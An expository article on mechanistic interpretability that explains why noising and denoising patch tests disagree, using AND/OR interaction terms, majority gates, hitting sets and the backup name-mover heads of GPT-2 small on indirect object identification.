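# AND-like and OR-like structure in neural networks, and why tests of necessity and sufficiency disagree

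## How researchers test whether a component is necessary or sufficient

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. Much of the work consists of interventions, in which researchers run the network, overwrite the output of one part with another value, and check whether the behaviour changes. A component is any part that researchers can intervene on in this way: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, a learned feature, or a connection between two of these.

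Researchers call a component necessary if the behaviour fails when they remove the component's contribution, and sufficient if restoring that contribution alone brings the behaviour back. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn against treating these as two measures of one quantity, "importance", and expecting them to agree. They note that neither result implies the other and that the two are usually not complements.

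### The transformer and the example task

Nearly all the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector is the residual stream, and it works as a running sum. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the vector at each position separately. If h₀ is the starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add, then the stream after n layers is

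hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

The model computes logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, from the final sum at the last position. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that this additive form lets researchers split a computation into contributions from single components. But each component computes its term from the sum so far, so changing an early term can alter every later one.

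The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, while John is its subject. A short algorithm solves it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads. Three of these, the name mover heads, carry out the last step. They put on average 59 percent of their attention on "Mary" and copy what they attend to into the output.

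Researchers measure the behaviour by subtracting John's logit from Mary's. This logit difference, or margin, averages 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of the same kind and is positive in 99.3 percent of them. Since logits are on a logarithmic scale, a margin of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Mary's probability averages only 49 percent, because many other words could follow. The margin is useful because components that raise both names' logits equally don't affect it.

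### Noising and denoising

Both tests need a second prompt, matched to the first, on which the model does not produce the behaviour. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) change a single name to get "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. A forward pass on the original sentence is the clean run, and one on the altered sentence is the corrupted run. The altered sentence is an ordinary instance of the task, so the Mary-minus-John margin changes sign, from about +3.56 to about −3.56 on average.

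Take one of the name movers, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting both from zero). Denoising it takes three passes:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of head 9.9.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the margin.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the stored clean value. Every later layer recomputes from there.

Zhang and Nanda express the result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

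recovery = (patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin).

A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the margin, and 1 means it restored the full clean margin. With the figures above, a patch that raises the margin from −3.56 to 0 scores 0.5, and the model then rates the two names as equally likely. Denoising tests sufficiency, which here means whether this one head's clean output is enough to bring back "Mary" when the rest of the run still starts from the wrong sentence.

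Noising, the reverse procedure, tests necessity. The researcher stores the output of head 9.9 from the corrupted run, where the head copies "John", and writes it into the clean run. If the margin collapses, the head's clean output was necessary for the answer "Mary". If the margin barely changes, that output was not necessary, at least while the rest of the model was intact.

Zhang and Nanda denoised all 144 heads one at a time, counting a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the average. They detected only one of the three name movers, which write the answer, and three of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention away from "John". These results depend partly on the threshold, but Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit required manual inspection and finer-grained patching of single connections.

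The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction of the patch. Swapping the giver leaves the sentence an indirect-object problem, so the test can't detect components that do the same work in both versions, such as whatever establishes that a name should come next. Wang and colleagues used a wider corruption with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", which also removes the information that one name is a duplicate. Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow changes for exploring and wide ones for confirming a finished hypothesis. They note that narrow changes also raise the sensitivity of denoising, which is typically low, and reduce that of noising, which is typically high. With either kind of change, a patching result concerns the difference between two prompts, so it may not hold for the same component in other contexts.

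### What takes the place of a removed contribution

A component has no "off" value, so researchers who remove its output have to replace it with something. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over some reference set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on a different prompt (noising is resample ablation with a matched prompt). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) distinguishes the first two by splitting a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation deletes both, while mean ablation deletes only the deviation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, possibly because later components rely on the average as a constant offset. They switched to means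 over the three-name sentences, which remove the information about which name a head passes on but keep the fact that it passes on a name. The choice of replacement often matters little for a removal test. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that removing the components it identified gave results within seven points of each other under zero, mean and resample ablation.

### Restoring a component and keeping it alone

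"Sufficient" has two meanings in this literature, and papers conflate them. One refers to restoration, the denoising test described above, in which researchers put a component's clean output into an otherwise corrupted run. The other refers to isolation, in which they run the clean prompt and ablate everything except the component.

The survey by Barez and colleagues contains both. Its appendix defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, which describes isolation, and then gives as the test a patch from a clean run into a corrupted one, where everything else is active too. Its proposed evaluation framework scores isolation. Write M for the model's performance on the behaviour and S for the set of components under study:

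- necessity = 1 − (M with S replaced) / (M of the intact model)
- sufficiency = (M with everything outside S replaced) / (M of the intact model)

Others use restoration. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) measures a head's sufficiency by injecting the head's output into a control prompt with a different question and checking whether the original answer becomes more probable. The paper then ranks heads by necessity and sufficiency combined, so a head's rank doesn't show which of the two tests it passed.

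A made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how restoration and isolation can give opposite results for the same component. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". In the restoration test, the model runs on a corrupted prompt of random words. Restoring the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize", because that output comes from a run in which both words were present. In the isolation test, the model runs on the clean prompt but the head's output is replaced, so the neuron doesn't receive "Nobel" and doesn't activate. Restoration includes the effects of all the upstream computation that produced the component's stored output, while isolation removes them.

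Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, found the same conflict in Qwen3-14B, a language model with 1,600 attention heads, as it assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The first letter of each code stands for a broad clinical area, and Saha Roy ranked the heads by how much removing each one reduced the model's margin for that letter. Mean-ablating the top forty heads for a given summary removed more than the whole margin, so the choice flipped. Copying the clean outputs of those forty heads into a run on another patient's summary recovered 0.78 of the original choice. But the top heads could not produce the choice in isolation. When Saha Roy kept only those heads and mean-ablated the rest, the margin was about −0.6 times the clean one, whether the set held three heads or a hundred.

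Saha Roy argues that isolation is the wrong test here. Ablating some 1,560 heads removes the base on which the whole model runs, along with any heads that promote a different letter. The test therefore measures whether the chosen heads work without the rest of the model, which nobody had claimed. This point holds even though Saha Roy turned to restoration only after isolation had failed, because a test that fails at every set size gives no way to distinguish a good set from a poor one. Restoration is conditional too, however, because it shows that the transplanted heads are sufficient given everything the two runs share. The other patient's run contains the same list of 5,651 codes and the same instructions, and the model is already in the middle of writing a code, so the heads only have to determine which code it writes.

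Isolation is the more natural test for claims about a whole circuit, meaning a subset of components proposed to carry out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads at the positions where they act, mean-ablated the other heads, and still measured a margin of 3.10, or 87 percent of the original. This isolation was only partial, because they left every MLP layer intact. Isolation scores also depend heavily on the replacement value, so they mean little unless that value is reported with them. When *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components it had found, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases under zero ablation and in 3 percent under resampling. The paper attributes the higher figure to the fact that zeroing everything outside the circuit also deletes the components that push against the right answer.

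Heimersheim and Nanda give the clearest definitions for single components. A component is individually necessary if noising it alone breaks the behaviour, and individually sufficient if denoising it alone restores the behaviour.

### Two cases in which the tests disagree

Some components can produce a behaviour by themselves, yet the model still performs it when they are removed. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes one in a small transformer. Induction heads continue repeated patterns, so after "A B … A" they predict "B". With every second-layer head switched off except one, Head 3, the model solved its task with about 98 percent accuracy. This test left the layer below intact, so it avoids most of Saha Roy's objection. With only Head 3 switched off, accuracy was again about 98 percent, because the weaker heads together compensated. A researcher who ran only one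 of these tests could conclude either that Head 3 hardly matters (from removal) or that it accounts for nearly all of the model's performance (from isolation). Similarly, ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once reduces the margin by only 5 percent, because backup heads take over.

A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, noising the first-layer head breaks the behavior because the neuron above it no longer receives "Nobel". Denoising the same head in a run on random words doesn't restore the behavior, because the neuron receives "Nobel" but not "Peace". A sweep of noising experiments therefore finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while a sweep of denoising experiments over the same components finds only the neuron. The sweeps differ because of how the components combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness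 in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising cannot recover every input of an OR gate and that denoising cannot recover every input of an AND gate.

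## How AND and OR structure make the two tests disagree

Simple arithmetic with two components is enough to show why the tests disagree. Suppose a behaviour depends only on components A and B, each of which can hold its clean or its corrupted value. Let f(11) be the strength of the behaviour when both components hold clean values, f(10) when only A does, f(01) when only B does, and f(00) when neither does. In a larger network, f(S) is the strength of the behaviour when the components in the set S hold clean values and all others hold corrupted ones.

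For now, assume that the components work in parallel, so neither uses the other's output and overwriting one doesn't change the other. Restoration and isolation are then the same test, because restoring S in the corrupted run and corrupting everything outside S in the clean run both produce the mixture that f(S) describes. Backup heads and multi-step lookups break the parallel assumption, and the next two sections drop it.

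The two scores for A are:

noising score of A = f(11) − f(01)

denoising score of A = f(10) − f(00)

Both scores compare a run in which A is clean with a run in which A is corrupted. The only difference between the two comparisons is the value of B, which stays clean during noising and corrupted during denoising. The scores can therefore differ only if A's effect depends on B.

### The two truth tables

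Let the behaviour count as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| clean | corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 |
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 |

Noising A moves us from the bottom row to the row above it. Under AND, the behaviour drops from 1 to 0, so A is individually necessary. Under OR, it stays at 1 because B is still clean. Denoising A moves us from the top row to the second. Under AND, the behaviour stays at 0 because B is still corrupted. Under OR, it rises to 1, so A is individually sufficient. The same holds for B, since both tables are symmetric in A and B.

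The earliest statement of this in interpretability seems to be by Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a blog post about a fast approximation to patching. The passage also appeared separately in June 2023 as *How to Think About Activation Patching*. Heimersheim and Nanda turned it into a worked example in April 2024. They added a third component, C, which computes the gate and is the only one of the three connected to the output. C passes both tests under either gate. As in their "Nobel Peace" circuit, noising finds every part of the AND circuit and denoising finds only C. In the OR circuit it is the other way round. (One sentence of their OR example has "denoising" where it should have "noising".)

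There is a closer connection between the tests than the table suggests. Noising A and denoising B create the same run, with A corrupted and B clean. The noising score of A is how far this run falls below the clean one, and the denoising score of B is how far it rises above the corrupted one. Together they make up the full effect:

noising score of A + denoising score of B = f(11) − f(00)

When two components, A and B, work in parallel, B alone restores the whole behaviour exactly when noising A doesn't reduce it, so B is sufficient exactly when A is unnecessary.

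Redundancy can involve more than two components. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses an idealised network in which several carriers each hold enough signal to flip a decision, so patching any one of them flips the decision but ablating any one does not. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often call successfully patched components "the" mechanism, although other pathways might have worked equally well.

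### The gap between the scores

Subtracting the denoising score of A from its noising score gives

f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00).

This gap is the interaction term: the joint effect, f(11) − f(00), minus the effects of each component alone, f(10) − f(00) and f(01) − f(00). The expression treats A and B alike, so both components have the same gap. For AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and for OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the behaviour is a sum of separate contributions from A and B, the gap is 0 and the tests agree.

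Real effects are rarely all or nothing. Suppose the margin is 4 with both components clean, 3 with either one clean, and 0 with neither. Noising A lowers the margin by 4 − 3 = 1, and denoising A raises it by 3 − 0 = 3. The interaction term is 4 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2, which equals the noising effect minus the denoising effect, 1 − 3. Each component is 75 percent sufficient and 25 percent necessary. The pair is OR-like without being a perfect OR gate, and whether a researcher calls either component "important" depends on the test and the cutoff. The single noising scores add up to only 2, so they underestimate the effect of corrupting both components, which lowers the margin by 4.

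The formula applies to any component of any network if B stands for everything that bypasses A. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove this for transformers, where the residual stream always carries information around the patched component. They measured both scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in the corrupted sentence. Denoising head 9.9, the name mover from the previous section, raised the margin by 2.575, the largest increase for any head. Noising it lowered the margin by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest decrease. The interaction term is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, so the head is strongly OR-like with respect to the rest of the model.

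Epidemiologists used the same quantity before AI researchers did, and call it mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* credits the statistician Tyler VanderWeele with the decomposition in which it appears. In epidemiology, the "component" might be a biological intermediate between an exposure and a disease.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive where the interaction comes from. Let δA be the change in the component's output between the clean and corrupted runs, and δB the change in what bypasses it. If the later layers compute a smooth function of the residual stream, then

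interaction = δAᵀ H δB,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, averaged over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure how much the effect of one change depends on another. If the later layers are linear over that region, H is zero and the two tests agree exactly. The gap also shrinks when the prompts are so similar that δA and δB are small.

Their measurements fit this. When the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. So the size of the disagreement depends on the model and the corrupted prompt as well as the circuit. Networks compiled from hand-written programs with a tool called Tracr are a particularly easy case. In 99 of 129 such programs, the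 interaction was effectively zero for every component and input pair Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried. A discovery method that does well on these benchmarks may therefore never have been tested on the problem that the gates pose.

### What the sign can and cannot identify

A positive gap suggests AND and a negative gap suggests OR, but two causes can also combine in other ways. Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, list all sixteen ways in which a yes-or-no outcome can depend on two yes-or-no causes. In ten of them, the effect of one cause depends on the other. A patching experiment requires the behaviour to be present in the clean run and absent in the corrupted one. If A and B account for the whole difference between the runs, only four patterns meet this requirement: AND, OR, A alone, and B alone. Their interaction terms are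 +1, −1, 0 and 0, so the sign identifies the gate in this narrow setting.

The interaction term no longer reliably identifies AND or OR structure when A and B are two heads among many, because restoring only these two may not bring the behaviour back. Suppose A works only while B is corrupted. Then f(10) = 1 and the other three values are 0, so the interaction term is −1, the same as for OR, even though B blocks A and can't replace it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in GPT-2 small. The heads that detect the repeated name have positive interaction terms, which fits an AND, since later heads depend on them. But two heads that push the model towards the wrong name also have positive terms, and they fit neither AND nor OR.

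Toxicologists have a different objection to inferring mechanisms from interaction terms. Howard and Webster describe a "sham combination", in which a researcher treats two doses of one substance as if they were two substances. If the response levels off at high doses, the second dose adds less than the first and the interaction term is negative. If the response accelerates, the term is positive. Most toxicologists consider it absurd to conclude that a substance interacts with itself. In a neural network, a negative term may also mean only that the output has levelled off, so a separate section covers thresholds on summed contributions.

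### More than two components

For a set T of any size, define its interaction term as

I(T) = sum over all subsets R of T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × f(R),

where |T| is the number of components in T. For one component this is f(A alone) − f(none), its denoising score. For two it is the four-part expression above. For three it is

f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(none),

which is whatever the single and pairwise terms haven't yet accounted for.

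The alternating signs make f(S) equal the sum of I(T) over all subsets T of S, including the empty set, whose term is f(none). *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) proves this for masked inputs to a network. When the sum is written out in full, f(R) for each proper subset R of S appears equally often with a plus and a minus, so these terms cancel and only f(S) remains.

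The gap for a component i now takes one step. Its noising score is f(all) − f(all but i). Any interaction term that doesn't contain i appears in both of these and cancels, which leaves the terms that contain i. One of them is the term for i alone, its denoising score. Hence:

noising score of i − denoising score of i = sum of I(T) over all sets T that contain i and at least one other component.

(Vaidyanathan and colleagues have a related expansion that starts from the clean run. Their "cross-interaction" has the opposite sign for pairs, so an AND-like pair comes out negative.)

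The sum has one term for two components, three for three components, and 2^143 − 1 (about 10^43) for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so the gap can be zero even when the components don't simply add up.

With majority voting, both tests can miss components that matter. Suppose the behaviour appears whenever at least two of three components are clean. Restoring one component when all three are corrupted has no effect, because two are needed. Corrupting one when all three are clean also has no effect, because the other two are enough. Each component therefore scores 0 on both tests, as a component that plays no part would, even though the three together produce the entire behaviour.

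Each pair has an interaction term of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, because two components together produce the behaviour and neither does alone. The triple has a term of 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2, because the three pairwise terms sum to 3 and the behaviour can't exceed 1. Each component belongs to two pairs and to the triple, so its gap is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

Patching pairs reveals this case, since corrupting any two components breaks the behaviour and restoring any two brings it back. But if the behaviour needs three out of five components, patching pairs has no effect either, because corrupting two leaves three intact and restoring two is one too few. In general, when a behaviour needs k out of n components, noising has no effect until it covers n − k + 1 of them, and denoising has none until it covers k. AND is the case k = n and OR is the case k = 1. These are the only two cases in which patching single components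 is certain to have an effect.

Averaging over prompts can also hide interactions. Similarly, Howard and Webster point out that additive risks in a population do not prove that two causes act independently, because people in whom the causes interact in opposite ways can offset each other. Suppose A and B form an AND gate on half the prompts and an OR gate on the other half. Both components average 0.5 on noising and 0.5 on denoising, just as they would if each supplied half of the behaviour on every prompt. Computing the interaction term for each prompt before averaging would distinguish the two cases.

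### How a network can build the gates

Nothing exotic is needed to produce either gate. Many neurons apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let a and b be 1 when the corresponding component is clean and 0 when it is corrupted. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses the standard construction for AND:

A AND B = ReLU(a + b − 1)

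With one clean input the sum inside is 0, so the neuron is silent, and with two it is 1. For k inputs, as *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) shows, the neuron subtracts k − 1 instead of 1. OR takes an extra step:

A OR B = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

Here the neuron is active only if both inputs are 0. The next layer multiplies its output by a negative weight and adds a constant, so the neuron in effect switches the behaviour off when both inputs are missing.

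The outer "1 −" is unavoidable. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) states as a lemma that no single ReLU unit can compute OR. With two inputs, a and b, the unit computes ReLU(ua + vb + c). To output 1 when exactly one input is 1, it needs u + c = 1 and v + c = 1. To output 1 when both inputs are 1, it needs u + v + c = 1. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives c = 1, so the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are 0, where OR is 0.

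Intermediate cases are combinations of a sum and a gate. The graded example above, with margins of 4, 3, 3 and 0, is

3a + 3b − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1).

Each component contributes 3 directly, and one neuron subtracts 2 when both are present. The coefficient of the neuron is the interaction term.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built the OR gate into a toy transformer with one layer and two heads, and used it to test three automatic circuit-finding methods. None found exactly the two inputs. The paper's own method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and makes a removal permanent if the output barely changes. It removed the first head's connection, which made no difference, but kept the second's because removing that as well changed the output. The input it keeps depends only on the order in which it tests the connections.

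A gradient-based method found neither head because, with both inputs at 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, where the function is flat and a small change in either input has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* repeated the test with an AND gate. When the methods used denoising, greedy search recovered one input of the AND and the gradient method recovered neither. The gradient method failed for the same reason as before, since the sum inside the AND neuron is also −1 at the corrupted starting point a = b = 0.

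### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

An OR for the behaviour is an AND for its failure, as illustrated by the OR neuron, which detects two missing inputs. "A OR B" fails only if both A and B are corrupted. An AND for the behaviour is an OR for its failure, because "A AND B" fails if either input is corrupted.

Call a set of components sufficient if restoring it brings the behaviour back, and breaking if corrupting it destroys the behaviour. The smallest such sets, from which no member can be dropped, are:

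| The behaviour needs | Smallest sufficient sets | Smallest breaking sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| A or B | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| any two of A, B, C | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |

Swapping the two columns turns AND into OR but leaves majority unchanged, because majority has the same sets in both columns. None of those sets has only one member, so noising and denoising both miss majority.

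Either column determines the other. A sufficient set must share at least one component with every breaking set. Otherwise a researcher could corrupt the breaking set while keeping the whole sufficient set clean, and the behaviour would have to be both absent and present. The smallest sufficient sets are exactly the smallest sets that share a component with every breaking set (mathematicians call these minimal hitting sets), and the same holds with the two kinds of set swapped. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this for the input features of a classifier, where a "why" explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction and a "why not" explanation is a set whose change could alter it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) has an example that amounts to an AND gate, in which features 2 and 3 are sufficient together and changing either one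 is enough to alter the outcome.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the result to circuits. Finding the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour normally means searching through a huge number of subsets. The paper's algorithm instead looks for small breaking sets and computes the smallest set that contains at least one component from each. No valid circuit can be smaller than this set. In tests on image classifiers, with breaking sets of up to three components, circuits found by greedy search sometimes matched this bound, which proves that no smaller ones existed.

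All this requires monotonicity, which means that making another component clean never destroys the behaviour. The same paper describes a toy circuit without this property, in which one component carries the right answer and two others carry copies of an irrelevant signal that cancel out. Removing one copy ruins the output because nothing cancels the other. Each copy therefore passes the test of individual necessity, even though removing both leaves the output correct.

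Language models aren't monotone either. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When the circuit is corrupted, the remaining heads push the output towards the wrong name, so corrupting them too partly restores the margin. The exchange between sufficient and breaking sets is therefore only a guide for real models, although it is exact for ideal gates.

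"AND-like" and "OR-like" describe a set of components together with an outcome, because switching to the other outcome swaps the two labels. If either of two heads is enough for the model to answer "Mary", then both must be corrupted before it answers "John", so the pair is OR-like for "Mary" and AND-like for "John". *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves a version of this for words in a prompt, where an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction when present and masked words are swapped. Measuring the margin in favour of the other answer reverses the sign of every f, and therefore the sign of the interaction term.

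This matters whenever the corrupted prompt is itself an ordinary instance of the task. Nanda points out that when the two prompts differ only by swapped names, a researcher could call either one the clean prompt. Exchanging them also swaps the right and wrong answers, which reverses the sign of the interaction term. A data set that uses every pair in both directions will therefore have an average interaction of exactly zero, whatever gates the model contains. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the near-perfect agreement between their rankings for swapped names to the similarity of the prompts, but this reversal would also push the rankings toward agreement if their sample was roughly balanced. A corrupted sentence with three unrelated names avoids the problem because it has no competing right answer.

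## Backup attention heads as an imperfect OR gate

The two components in the previous section worked in parallel, so removing one left the other unchanged. In language models, a redundant component can instead respond to the loss of another. In the best-known case, a few main attention heads normally produce the behaviour, and backup heads increase their output when researchers remove the main ones. The behaviour survives as long as either group works, but this is only partly like an OR gate, because a backup head's output depends on whether the main heads have already written the answer.

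### The knockout that barely mattered

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. This separates a head's direct effect on the logits from its effects through other heads. Three heads, the name movers 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, had large positive direct effects. Two others, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, had large negative direct effects. They also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit.

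Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated the three known ones together, which lowered the margin by only 5 percent. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, heads that had raised the margin only slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also pushed less against "Mary", and one of them, head 10.7, now pushed towards it.

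From the heads that now raised the margin, Wang and colleagues picked eight and called them backup name movers. The criteria were an effect above 2 percent, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary, and no membership of another group. In the intact model these eight heads behaved in different ways:

- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attended to "Mary" and copied it, much as the name movers do.
- 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copied both.
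- 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and copied that.
- 9.7 attended to the second "John". Wang and colleagues describe it as copying this name in their main text, but as writing against it in the appendix.

Another of their tests suggests how much the backups can contribute. They isolated the circuit and then removed heads from it one after another. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.62 to 2.11, and then removing six of the backups as well lowered it to 0.81. The order matters because the second drop includes whatever the backups had taken over from the name movers.

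At least two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be responding to the knockout. Every head in a layer reads the residual stream as it was before that layer added anything. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so their output never reaches these two heads, which write the same thing whether or not the name movers are working. If the two heads' measured effect on the margin rose after the knockout, the cause must be in later MLPs or the final normalisation. Or they may have been above the cutoff all along.

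### Why a perfect backup fails both tests

For the other six, an idealised model shows what to expect from patching. What follows is a derivation, not a measurement.

Let A stand for the three name movers together and B for a backup that can replace them. Let x be 1 if the run contains the information that points to "Mary" and 0 if it doesn't. Left alone, A writes the answer whenever x is 1. B reads the stream after A has written to it, and writes the answer only if the information is there and the answer isn't:

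B = x AND NOT A = x(1 − A).

The behaviour is present if either A or B writes the answer. When A is overwritten, B recomputes its output, but when B itself is overwritten, B keeps the value it was given.

| Run | x | A | B | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | present |
| corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | absent |
| clean, A noised | 1 | 0 | 1 | present |
| clean, B noised | 1 | 1 | 0 | present |
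| clean, both noised | 1 | 0 | 0 | absent |
| corrupted, A denoised | 0 | 1 | 0 | present |
| corrupted, B denoised | 0 | 0 | 0 | absent |

A behaves like an input to an OR gate, since it is individually sufficient but not individually necessary. B is neither, because its output is 0 in both runs. In the clean run A has already produced the behaviour, and in the corrupted run the input lacks the information B uses. Both patches therefore replace a 0 with a 0, so these two tests cannot distinguish B from a head unrelated to the task, even though B can produce the behaviour without A.

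This breaks rules that held for parallel components. The noising score of A and the denoising score of B are both 0, so they no longer add up to the full effect of 1. The two patches also no longer create the same run, because B recomputes to 1 when A is noised but stays at its stored value of 0 when B is denoised. The exchange between breaking sets and sufficient sets fails too. The only minimal breaking set is {A, B}, so the hitting-set rule implies that A and B are each sufficient, but restoring B alone does nothing.

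Restoration and isolation tests disagree again here. If a researcher runs the clean prompt and removes A, B produces the answer by itself, so B passes an isolation test that leaves x in place. B fails ordinary denoising because the stored value comes from the intact clean run, in which B did nothing. It would pass if the stored value came from the run with A removed.

Two heads can instead be active together, with A and B both writing the answer whenever x is 1 and either one being enough. Noising A, noising B, noising both and denoising A then give the same results as in the table. Only denoising B differs, because B's clean output now contains the answer and restores the behaviour. Researchers can also distinguish the cases by noising A while freezing B at its clean output, so that B can't respond. The behaviour remains if both heads are active and disappears if B is an ideal backup.

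Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by constructing a network in which a backup component and an irrelevant one have the same activation and gradient, and removing either one alone has no effect. The backup matters only after the main component is removed. A score based only on these three quantities in the intact model therefore cannot distinguish the backup from the irrelevant component.

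Their example is not quite the one above, though. If b is the backup's activation, their output is proportional to

A + (1 − A)b,

which is the arithmetic formula for A OR b. In the intact model b is 1, so this backup is fully active and the later network ignores it as long as A works. Denoising would find it, because a stored value of b = 1 brings the output back in a run where A is 0. A backup that is silent in the clean run escapes denoising as well.

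### How silent the real backups are

Wang and colleagues' appendix shows that the real heads are imperfect backups. All eight attended to names before the knockout, and several of those that took over had already raised the margin slightly in the intact model.

Gong and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on prompts from a single template. The eight backups together contributed 0.57 directly to a margin of 2.57. When the three name movers were zeroed, the backups' direct contribution rose to 1.68 and the margin fell only to 2.29. The backups therefore contribute about a third as much before the name movers are zeroed as they do after. Restoring their clean outputs in a corrupted run should recover some of the margin, but far less than the backups can supply. If the corrupted margin is near zero and nothing else responds, the restored outputs would recover 0.57, or 22 percent of the clean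 margin.

Gong and colleagues also ran the freezing test, holding the eight backups at their outputs in the intact model after removing the name movers. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the rise in the backups' output does some of the repair. But that rise was 1.11, about twice the loss from preventing it, so other components probably made up part of the difference. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of the separate removals, as expected from an OR-like set.

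Gong and colleagues looked for backups without knowing them in advance. They measured how much removing each head changed the output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and ranked the heads by how much this effect grew. A randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary single-head removal and 50 percent for chance. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for damage and depth, the figure was 40 percent. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

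Yet one control in the same study did almost as well without removing anything. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers' output from prompt to prompt, which gave 93 percent. The proof that measurements of an intact network can miss a backup applies to measurements of one component at a time, not to correlations between components. In GPT-2 small, the backups seem to be active alongside the name movers enough to make them fairly easy to recognise.

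The list of eight documented backups is itself an imprecise standard. Only four of them were among the eight heads with the most growth, but freezing those eight caused a drop of 0.90, more than freezing the documented eight. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve tests with different groups of removed heads, growth and measured repair agreed in direction in eleven, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12.

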